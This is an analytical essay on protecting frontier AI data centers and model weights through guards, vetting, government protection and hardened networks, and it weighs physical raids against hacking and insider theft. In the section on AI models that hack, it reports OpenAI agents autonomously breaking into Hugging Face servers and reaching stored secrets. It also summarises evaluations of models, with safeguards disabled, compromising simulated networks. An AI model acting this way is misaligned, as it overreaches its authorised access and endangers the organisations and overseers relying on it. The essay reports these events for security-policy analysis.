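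### Lost talent, delay and monitoring

Strict vetting could drive away the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

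Just Security proposes vetting people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality, and reserving the deepest checks for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. Under an existing rule on defense exports, screening similarly covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there.

This objection is much weaker for guards, because requiring them to be citizens would do almost no harm to AI research. However, US law generally forbids employers to require citizenship unless a law or government contract calls for it.

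Approval delays affect both guards and researchers. If a foreign employee needs an export license, the employer has to apply for that person individually and keep them away from the controlled work until the license is granted. A company can vet guards while the building is under construction, but one that wants to reach SL5 within six months may have to rely on provisional access. It could pair each new guard with a fully vetted one, though this would require a larger force.

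Monitoring is a more lasting burden, and the Task Force doesn't yet know how much of it is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. The files are also a risk, because a foreign intelligence service would value a list of every guard's debts and relatives abroad. RAND mentions the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. The stolen records included SF-86 forms, the questionnaires used for security clearances. A company that collects similar files needs to guard them nearly as carefully as its model weights.

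### Cleared people who spied

Government vetting fails too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two lie detector tests during that time. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the US Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she stayed for 16 years. The closest parallel to a data center guard is Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who guarded the US embassy in Moscow. He gave the KGB embassy floor plans and the names of American agents, and a court-martial convicted him of spying in 1987.

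RAND also draws on two large leaks by people with clearances. Snowden, an intelligence contractor, gave his material to journalists, and a CIA engineer gave the Vault 7 hacking tools to WikiLeaks. A developer would be no better off if its weights ended up on a public website than if they went to a spy agency.

It is hard to tell from such cases how well vetting works, since the people investigators turned away rarely make the news. The cases are still a good reason to limit what any one trusted person can do, which is the purpose of the two-person rule. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who jointly approve sensitive actions, to reduce the chance of collusion. A company could do the same with its guards.

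Rotating guards at random protects against collusion less than one might expect. Suppose 2 of a site's 50 guards work for the same foreign service, and the site picks two guards at random each night for one post. The chance of picking both is 1 in 1,225 on any given night, but about 26% at least once over a year. The two couldn't choose the night, which would make a raid difficult to plan. Planting a device takes much less planning, so the site would still have to inspect the machines after guards had been near them.

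## Government and military protection at the highest levels

A company can hire guards, vet them and rotate their posts, but it can't search intelligence files, shoot down missiles or hold off an army. RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. Later proposals for that help range from having agencies warn companies about foreign spies to having the government own the data center and the military guard it.

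### Warnings, tests and clearances

Companies can provide some of their own counterintelligence. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had hired 33 people for such work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Some of the industry's recruits are former intelligence officers. They may know how a foreign service usually approaches people, but they no longer have their old agency's files and so may not know whom that service has approached recently.

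Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that US intelligence agencies fill this gap by collecting information on state threats to AI systems, sending companies regular and emergency warnings, and speeding up clearances so that key staff can read the warnings. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

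Nevo also wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. They would use unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. Private testers can also attempt physical intrusion, but Nevo argues that they can't replicate a state's advanced techniques. Government testers would also be useful for judging the guards of a company that approves its own site.

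In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, political scientist Arnold (2025) argues for much more government control and compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs. The riskiest models would come under "something closer to military-grade governance". The government would audit the data centers and vet and clear the staff. A new classification system would treat these models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated.

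Classifying the weights would remove one obstacle to getting security clearances for guards, since guarding the weights could then count as work that requires a clearance. Arnold doesn't propose soldiers or any other armed force, despite the title.

### Rules and inspections

Someone would have to write the rules for Arnold's audits and enforce them. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US programs that impose security standards on companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such a program needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, compliance checks and ways to enforce the rules. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

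They then rated four arrangements for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

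These are judgments about programs that don't exist yet, so the order matters more than the exact labels. Enforced standards would need a new law, and Mitch and colleagues imagine a new institute in the Commerce Department to run them. Inspectors could visit in person, government testers could try to break in, and the institute could suspend a developer's operations. It could therefore require a protective force and stage mock attacks to test it.

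Authorization for federal sales is easier to set up, but a company can decline it. The nuclear-style force of 82 people would cost about $12 million a year per site, or $144 million for a dozen sites. A company that expected to earn less than that from federal customers might give them up rather than hire the guards. An industry group would have a similar problem because members who dislike a guard requirement could vote it down or leave.

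Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single arrangement. They think strict government rules may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that a milder view of the risk may justify a lighter arrangement. A compromise might be to require armed guards only at sites with the most dangerous models, which would fit the study's principle that requirements should match a company's risk and capacity.

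### Federal land, federal guards and soldiers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known call for military-style protection in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on locking down the labs, he proposes air-gapped data centers with physical security comparable to the most secure military bases, including staff with security clearances, fortifications, heavy surveillance, strict access control and an on-site response team. He wants the same protection for data centers that only run finished models, and doubts that a private company could provide it without the government. The chapter doesn't specify how many responders a site needs or who should employ them.

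Building on a military base or other federal land could bring a facility closer to that standard by giving it controlled land around the site and perhaps an armed force nearby. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which have long histories of nuclear weapons work. The department was mainly looking for land and power. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a provision on data centers at military installations that likewise concerns energy and usage requirements.

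A company with a server hall on a military base may still need its own responders, for example if the nearest armed patrol is ten minutes away and has orders to protect an airfield. The lease should therefore state who responds to an alarm, how quickly, and whether they may enter the building.

Federal guards would have more legal authority than private guards, who usually have narrower powers of arrest than police officers and face state limits on their weapons. Congress has addressed the weapons limits at nuclear plants without making the guards federal employees. The Atomic Energy Act lets the nuclear regulator authorize the plants' private guards to carry weapons that state law would otherwise forbid. A similar law for data centers might be enough if the main obstacle is restrictions on weapons rather than staffing.

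Soldiers would add air defense, reinforcements and a link to military intelligence. Nevo, the most explicit about this, gives the Department of Defense responsibility for physical security, but only at data centers the government owns.

### Data centers that the government owns

Nevo proposes three steps. First, the departments of Defense and Energy and CAISI would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert an existing one. One of the two departments would then back small pilot sites that run models but don't do the main training. Finally, the government and companies would build full-size facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these facilities and partnerships with companies would operate them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

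The pilot sites would be useful before the large sites were ready. If a company discovered after training that its model was strategically important, it could move the model to a pilot site as an emergency measure. The move would protect the model only if the company deleted all other copies or protected them equally well. Guards and technicians could also train at the pilot sites.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends new technical standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies, and calls for these sites to withstand attacks by the most capable states. This could help protect the copy of a company's model that an agency runs, but not the copies the company keeps for research or other customers.

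Later in the essay, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of its own project to build the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, probably through a partnership with AI and cloud companies. That would mostly remove the question of whether to lend guards to a private company.

Government ownership does not guarantee good security. According to War on the Rocks, North Korean hackers took about 235 gigabytes of classified files from the South Korean military's consolidated data center in 2016. Soldiers outside the building could not have prevented the theft.

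The table sets out the forms of help, from lightest to heaviest.

| Help | Who proposes it | What a company can't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and realistic tests | Nevo | Secret intelligence and a state's own attack methods |
| Vetting and clearances | Arnold, Nevo | Searches of intelligence files |
| Federal land or bases | The US government, mainly for power and speed | Military or federal control of the surrounding land |
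| Federal guards | Nobody directly, though Aschenbrenner's standard might need them | Police powers and restricted weapons |
| Military defense | Nevo, for sites the government owns | Air defense and military reinforcements |
| Government-owned data centers | Nevo; Aschenbrenner expects a joint project | An owner that doesn't have to earn back the cost |

### What the US government had done by December 2026

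Congress has started with the AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 1513 of the annual defense act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and to weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains that the framework covers both physical and digital security and must address insiders. The standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. They could lead some AI companies to hire more guards, but a company that doesn't sell to the Pentagon could ignore them.

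Section 6601 of the same act is broader and directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. Arnold had supported a bill that would have the center write a similar playbook, covering physical security and contingency plans as well as hacking. Such guidance can recommend how many guards a company should hire, but companies don't have to follow it.

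A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, made it US policy to protect the country's technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its practical instructions are mainly about cybersecurity. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum issued the same month, deals more directly with the buildings. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, and requires the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies.

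According to Mondaq, the memorandum gave White House officials 90 days to write a roadmap for government computing, including the commissioning of high-security AI facilities. It gave agencies 120 days to form the partnerships with "willing" companies, which could cover vetting, threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and the physical security of data centers. Both deadlines had passed by mid-October. Even with a roadmap, a working facility would require much more work, and companies can decline to join the partnerships.

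None of these measures posts federal guards at a company's data center or requires every frontier developer to have armed guards. People outside government were still pressing for more in November. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) urged policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centers in general. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own national security responsibility, not as a private business decision. That paper is addressed to the president, who can give agencies orders without a new law, but a large guard force or a new facility would still need money from Congress.

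### Drones and missiles

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the structures and interrupted their power. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

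A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers the last kilometer in 36 seconds, and interlocking doors don't slow it down. It can hit transformers, generators and cooling equipment instead of the servers. This equipment is often outside the main building, and Brookings points out that losing it can take a large computing cluster offline.

Attackers can also launch drones from nearby. War on the Rocks suggests that data centers could face an attack like Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which drones flew out of trucks parked near Russian air bases. Patrols outside the fence might notice a suspicious truck, but finding one on a public road several kilometers away is a job for the police or an intelligence agency.

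Brookings lists reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defenses as possible protection, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. If a defense has a 90% chance of stopping each drone and 30 arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is about 96%. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each drone, the chance is still 26%. These figures assume that each drone succeeds or fails independently. If a swarm overwhelms the defenses, a drone is more likely to get through.

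US law generally forbids private companies to jam radio signals or shoot down aircraft, including drones, so a company can't close the gap in its defenses against air attack by buying more weapons. The company can put thicker walls around its electrical transformers, keep spares and run a backup site elsewhere. But stopping a missile takes radar and interceptors, which in practice the military would have to provide.

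A drone or missile strike could help someone steal model weights. Firefighters and repair crews would enter areas normally open only to the most trusted staff, and trucks would take away large numbers of damaged servers. Guards could help by checking who enters and tracking every drive that leaves.

### When an army arrives

RAND also cites examples of military takeovers. Soldiers entered data centers during Myanmar's coup, and in March 2022 Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, after a fight with its defenders. Ukrainian technicians kept the plant running under occupation.

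The Zaporizhzhia case suggests that even a guard force suitable for a nuclear plant probably couldn't hold off an army. Ten responders might delay a platoon long enough for someone to erase the encryption keys, but they couldn't defend the building for a week.

Erasing the keys is the better plan for weights. An occupier who captures a reactor can keep it from its owner and use it, but one who captures a data center may get only the chips and perhaps the staff, without a usable model. The keys have to be erased early, including any that employees on site could be threatened into handing over. The developer also needs a backup outside the occupied area, or erasing the keys will destroy its own model.

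An invasion is very unlikely in the US, which fits RAND's low score for a takeover. The risk is much greater for a data center near a hostile neighbor or in a country with a history of coups.

### Data centers abroad

Even if a US company controls the server hall at a foreign site, the host state controls the police, the army and the airspace. It also decides whether private guards may carry guns and whether American guards may enter the country. If the site relies on local police to respond within five minutes, those police could fail to come, or could come to enforce a court order against the company.

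Brookings adds that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always match US interests. A host can also gain leverage over the US because moving a large data center is expensive. The US might also take on new commitments to defend these sites, in which case Americans would pay for air defenses around a company's building in another country.

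In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to work with both countries, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the US in AI computing. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 against putting the most important clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies, partly because a host could seize them in a crisis. Hale (2026) reported in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* that by November 2026 Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centers abroad.

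A ban would leave fewer sites that a foreign army could seize, but it wouldn't remove the danger from drones. Defense.info argues that the vulnerability the Gulf strikes exposed also exists on American soil, in greater concentration, a few miles from the Pentagon. A ban could also hurt companies that can't get enough power or permits at home.

Brookings focuses on which work can go to which country. Customers' questions are better answered from nearby, while training can happen almost anywhere. A company could therefore train its best models at home and send only less sensitive ones abroad, which would also let the strongest guard force stay with the most important weights. This arrangement works less well if customers abroad want the newest model, because serving it locally puts a copy of its weights in the foreign facility.

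One possible model is an embassy, which the host's police can't enter without permission. Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg gives an Estonian government data center there similar protection. That agreement covers a state's own records in a friendly country, and one for a private company's campus would be much harder to negotiate. It also wouldn't stop a third country's drones. Brookings observes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the computers.

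Foreign data centers pose a security risk even when nobody attacks them. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company can rent a neighboring server. A protective force would let that company in as a customer under contract. The remedy is to keep sensitive models out of buildings with other tenants.

### Cost, delay and becoming a target

Under state protection, taxpayers would pay to guard assets owned by some of the world's richest companies. Nevo answers that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its models. A hidden flaw that an enemy plans to use in wartime, for example, costs the company nothing in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. Arnold describes the public money as a strategic co-investment.

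These are good reasons to make companies buy more security than they otherwise would, but not necessarily for the government to pay for it. US nuclear plants pay for their own guards, and a frontier developer can probably afford to do the same. The government could charge for services that only it can provide, such as intelligence checks and red teams. Public money makes more sense for Nevo's full-size facilities, because the government would own them.

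Heavy security also slows research, because researchers who need an escort to enter a room, or who can't bring a laptop into it, get less done. Nevo accepts that speed and security conflict, and proposes creating "optionality" by having the government develop the tools and facilities for SL5 now. Companies or agencies would adopt them only when the models warranted it. Building a secure pilot site doesn't slow anyone who isn't using it.

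The main weakness of this plan is the delay before protection is in place. If switching to SL5 takes six months, as the SL5 Task Force hopes, a company that decides in January won't have that protection until July. Stronger security in July would not recover weights stolen in March. The option is much more useful if someone sets the trigger in advance, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, than if executives and officials start to argue about it once the model exists.

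Stationing soldiers at a data center could also make it a more attractive target. Defense.info argues that once a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity, combining commercial and military work there becomes a liability. Iran's stated reason for striking the Bahrain facility supports this. That reason may have been a pretext, but troops at the gate and military software inside make a strike easier to justify.

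An attacker willing to burgle a company may hesitate to kill soldiers. Their presence signals that the government will treat a raid as an attack on the state. That might deter a covert team, but it would also make a failed raid much more dangerous for both countries. Keeping military work in separate buildings and using civilian guards at the company's own sites would avoid some of this risk. Air defense can't be civilian, so it seems better suited to a few critical sites than to every data center with a frontier model.

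### Guards who answer to the state

State guards can't protect weights from the state that commands them. In Myanmar, the country's own soldiers entered the data centers. Courts and a free press make such a seizure less likely, but if a government wanted to take a company's model, its own officers would already be guarding the facility.

Governments can control AI companies without guards. In June 2026, a US licensing order made Anthropic suspend two models worldwide. That order only stopped people from using the models, but a government that held the building, the keys and the staff could run a model itself, perhaps in secret and for purposes the company had refused. If the model could do the work of thousands of analysts or hackers, the few officials in charge of it would have great power and would need much less cooperation from others.

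Private protection also concentrates power, because a company that keeps such a model behind its own guards answers mainly to its executives and owners, whom voters can't remove. Government involvement could bring in inspectors, legislators and courts, though it could also bring secrecy that keeps them out. Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, nevertheless wants to classify the most dangerous models.

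As a partial remedy, federal guards could protect the outside of the building while the company's staff kept the encryption keys, split among people in several cities. Inspectors who report to Congress could check the logs of who had used the model. A determined government could still jail the key holders or order them to cooperate, but it would have to act against several people, some of whom might go to court or to the press.

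That separation is easier at a company's own data center than at one of Nevo's government-owned facilities, where the same government would own the machines, command the guards and choose the operator. The operator could hold the keys, but the government could replace it if it refused to hand them over.

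## How much guarding matters beside cyber and insider theft

Guards, whoever commands them, can stop only people who come to the building. A foreign state that wants model weights may be able to get them without sending anyone.

### The case against spending on guards

A foreign intelligence service can hack a company remotely with almost no risk of arrest, and can try again if it fails. It can also spend months persuading an employee to help. A raid puts armed agents at risk in another country, alerts the company at once and could cause an international crisis, so a sensible service would try it only as a last resort. On this view, a guard force blocks the one route that hardly anyone would choose, and the company should spend the money on securing its software and encryption keys and countering insider threats.

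The scores from 1 to 5 in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) support this view. The table compares some of the routes for a standard state operation (OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5).

| Route | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about (a zero-day) | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 5 | 5 |
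| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 3 | 5 |
| Hacking into an air-gapped network | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Training a copy on the model's answers | 2 | 3 |

At OC4, 29 of the 38 routes score higher than an armed break-in. At OC5, 20 do.

Nevo and colleagues also list eight urgent priorities for AI companies, such as keeping the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them. None mentions guards. They also cite severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security, including US nuclear power plants, whose armed responders cannot stop an intruder on the network.

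### What the scores leave out

The scores assume a target with only SL1 security, so a developer with much stronger software defenses should resist zero-days better than a score of 5 suggests, though the scores don't show how much better.

The air gap is an exception, because the experts assumed the target had one when they scored attacks on it. That row roughly shows what happens after a company disconnects its most sensitive machines. Hacking them then scores 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5, the same as an armed break-in. Bribery still scores 4 and 5, so a raid isn't the most likely route even then, but the difference is much smaller than it first appears.

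Partial help with a theft also counts as success, so a bribed employee who supplies one useful password counts as much as a raider who leaves with a readable drive.

### Known leaks and thefts

None of the best-known losses of weights or AI secrets involved a break-in. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA weights appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks came from copies the developers had chosen to share, so guards at their own data centers couldn't have prevented them.

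Other cases involved secrets or access. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discussed their technology. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker acted alone and had no ties to a foreign government. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets, which he had uploaded to a personal account. The reported breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 relied on a contractor's access.

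This record is surely incomplete. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A raid on a data center would be much harder to keep quiet than a hack, so the absence of raids is probably real, which favors the skeptics. But these companies' security was at roughly SL3 or below, and a thief who can log in has no reason to raid the building. The record is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do once logging in became very difficult.

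### AI models that hack

Hacking has become easier since RAND scored it in 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

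GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That is well below the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale gives an amateur. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An amateur can't buy a version without safeguards, but a state that stole the weights could remove them itself, so one successful theft could make the next one easier.

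Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Good defenses still seem to help. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its simulated network attacks but in only 52% of tasks involving evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did not successfully attack a fully hardened target, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

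AI models have also broken into real companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Stored secrets are typically passwords and keys, which a thief may need to read encrypted weights. Guards at the door cannot stop this kind of attack, because the company is already running the attacker on its own machines.

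AI could also weaken the layered defenses that high-security sites rely on. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to a US commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that layering breaks down against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learning where the holes are. Suppose a site has eight independent layers, as RAND wants at SL5, and each stops 90% of attempts. An attacker that must pass all eight in one attempt has a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding. An attacker that keeps its place after each success needs an average of ten tries per layer, or about 80 in total. Defenders therefore have to notice the failed tries and force the attacker back to the start.

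In April, Lohn called the risk of AI greatly improving China's ability to break into networks "more hypothetical than realized." The Hugging Face attack makes it less hypothetical, although no foreign state was behind it.

Cheaper hacking makes guards even less important for a developer whose weights are on a connected network. It also gives the developer a stronger reason to disconnect its best models, which would make guarding the building more important.

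### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on large numbers of the other model's answers. By April 2026 Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused China of doing this with American models, according to Lohn, who is unsure whether existing US law prohibits it. Later that year, researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces, the model's intermediate working, from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) says this could have made distillation cheaper.

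Guards cannot prevent distillation, but distillation requires access to the model's answers. Anthropic's Mythos was not generally available when Lohn testified, so China would have had to steal it just to learn what it could do. An outsider also cannot easily distill a model that a company keeps for its own research, so theft of the weights becomes a more important route.

### Secrets that people carry out in their heads

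Nobody can memorize terabytes of weights, as IAPS points out, but an engineer can explain a useful training method in conversation. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated it highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to states, to obtain such insights through people.

These insights also affect how long stolen weights stay valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train would cost about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two. A rival that learns the new techniques can therefore soon train a similar model, even if the original weights are never stolen.

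Guarding weights thus mostly delays rivals. That delay could be very valuable if the model can find software flaws or speed up research. But Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American models by about half a year, and a state that expects to catch up that soon has less reason to risk a raid.

### Rivals in the same building

Some physical attacks don't require a break-in. In a colocation data center, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Feldman warns that a rival that rents space there can walk in and plant a spying device or alter hardware. In 2024 US officials shut down a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming over fears of surveillance. But American and Chinese companies also lease space in the same data centers, and this gets little attention.

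Armed guards at a shared building would let tenants in, so locked cages, escorts and inspections would help more. Keeping sensitive weights out of shared buildings would also make it harder for a rival to measure the machines' electrical and radio signals, an attack that IAPS considers neglected.

### A simple model with three routes

Suppose an attacker tries hacking, an insider and a raid, with success chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. These figures are the midpoints of RAND's ranges for zero-days, bribes and armed break-ins at OC4. If the three results are independent, the weights are safe only if all three attempts fail:

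chance of theft = 1 − (1 − hacking) × (1 − insider) × (1 − raid)

This gives a chance of theft of 1 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.979. If guards cut the raid's chance of success to 0.05, the chance of theft falls only to 0.972. The table shows how much the same guards lower that chance after the company has hardened the other routes.

| Chance by hacking | Chance by insider | Theft without guards | Theft with guards | Reduction |
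|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.934 | 0.910 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.801 | 0.729 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.368 | 0.143 | 0.226 |

The guards cut the raid's chance of success by 0.25, but this prevents a theft only if hacking and the insider both fail. Their contribution is therefore 0.25 multiplied by the chance that both fail, which is 3% at the weak site and about 90% at the hardened one. The same guards prevent about 30 times as many thefts at the hardened site.

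The nuclear-style force in the earlier example would cost about $12 million a year. That is $16 million for each percentage point it takes off the chance of theft at the weak site, and about $530,000 at the hardened site.

### What the independence assumption hides

The model assumes the attacker tries every route, but a real attacker might try only the best one. At the weak site that would be hacking, and guards would make no difference. At the hardened site it would be the raid, if the attacker was willing to mount one, and guards would then cut the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.05.

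Hackers can also try far more often than raiders. If each hacking attempt has a 0.05 chance of succeeding and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.64. Guards at the otherwise hardened site would then lower the chance of theft from 0.76 to 0.68, a much smaller benefit than in the table. A hardened network has to withstand repeated attempts for as long as the weights are valuable.

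Attackers can also combine routes. An insider might tell raiders which rack to open, or a hacker might turn off the alarms. If this help raises the raid's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, guards who can still hold it to 0.05 are worth more than they are in the model, but they are worth less if the insider is one of them.

Some thefts require two steps. Suppose the weights are encrypted, and a thief needs both a drive from the building and a key from an employee. With a 30% chance of getting the drive and a 70% chance of getting the key, the theft succeeds 21% of the time. Guards who cut the chance of getting the drive to 5% reduce this to 3.5%, preventing five-sixths of the thefts even though the key is poorly protected. Cutting the chance of getting the key to 5% instead would reduce it to 1.5%.

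Guards can also help prevent intruders from planting a device for a later hack, so a company that counts only thefts in which weights are physically carried out will underestimate the value of its guards.

### Closed routes and the ones that remain

The best reply to the skeptics is that their argument depends on hacking staying easy. An air gap removes most remote attacks, leaving suppliers, insiders, leaking signals and people who get into the building. A state that still wants the weights has to use one of these, and may accept a risk it wouldn't have taken when hacking was enough.

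Nevo and colleagues warn that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Operators therefore can't ignore a building's physical security indefinitely, but they don't have to spend the same amount on defending against each kind of attack.

The reply also holds only if the company has no copy elsewhere that is easier to steal. If it also serves customers from the same weights in an ordinary internet-connected data center, a thief can steal them there instead. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. Armed guards around an isolated copy then add very little security, except against sabotage.

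### Whether any site can resist a top-priority effort

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Breaches of US intelligence agencies, which had far more experience with spies than any AI company, lend support to this view. IAPS observes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. States also operate on a large scale. Nevo and colleagues cite reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

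The inconvenience of the strictest measures is another reason for pessimism. A company unwilling to isolate its researchers' network may allow a few monitored connections and still call the network isolated. Its security could then appear to meet SL5 but be much weaker.

The optimists' narrower case rests on RAND's later design for an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, which gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than a research network does. But no one has publicly shown that such a site can withstand attacks by a determined state for years.

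The disagreement is partly about how long the protection has to last. If the model's chances of theft apply to each year separately, the hardened site has about a 74% chance of keeping its weights for two years with guards and about a 40% chance without them. Neither arrangement is fully secure, but the difference could matter a great deal for weights that will be out of date in two years.

Much of the dispute over guards is therefore about how well the other defenses can work. If nothing can stop a top-priority hacking or insider operation, the site will resemble the first row of the table, and guards will hardly affect theft. But if a company can make those routes very difficult, guards become one of the more useful defenses left to buy.

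### What to pay for first

Basic software security comes first because it is cheap and closes the easiest routes to theft. Lohn attributes most major past intrusions to poor practices such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing multi-factor authentication. A company should also delete spare copies of its weights, which costs little and leaves fewer places to guard.

In the three-route model, cutting the chance of a successful hack from 0.9 to 0.05 lowers the overall chance of theft by about 18 percentage points. Then cutting the insider's chance to 0.05 lowers it by another 43 points, and adding guards lowers it by a further 23. Adding the guards first would have lowered it by less than one point. The second step helps more than the first because securing one route has little effect while theft by another is still likely. A company that stops halfway could easily conclude, wrongly,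 that its security spending doesn't work.

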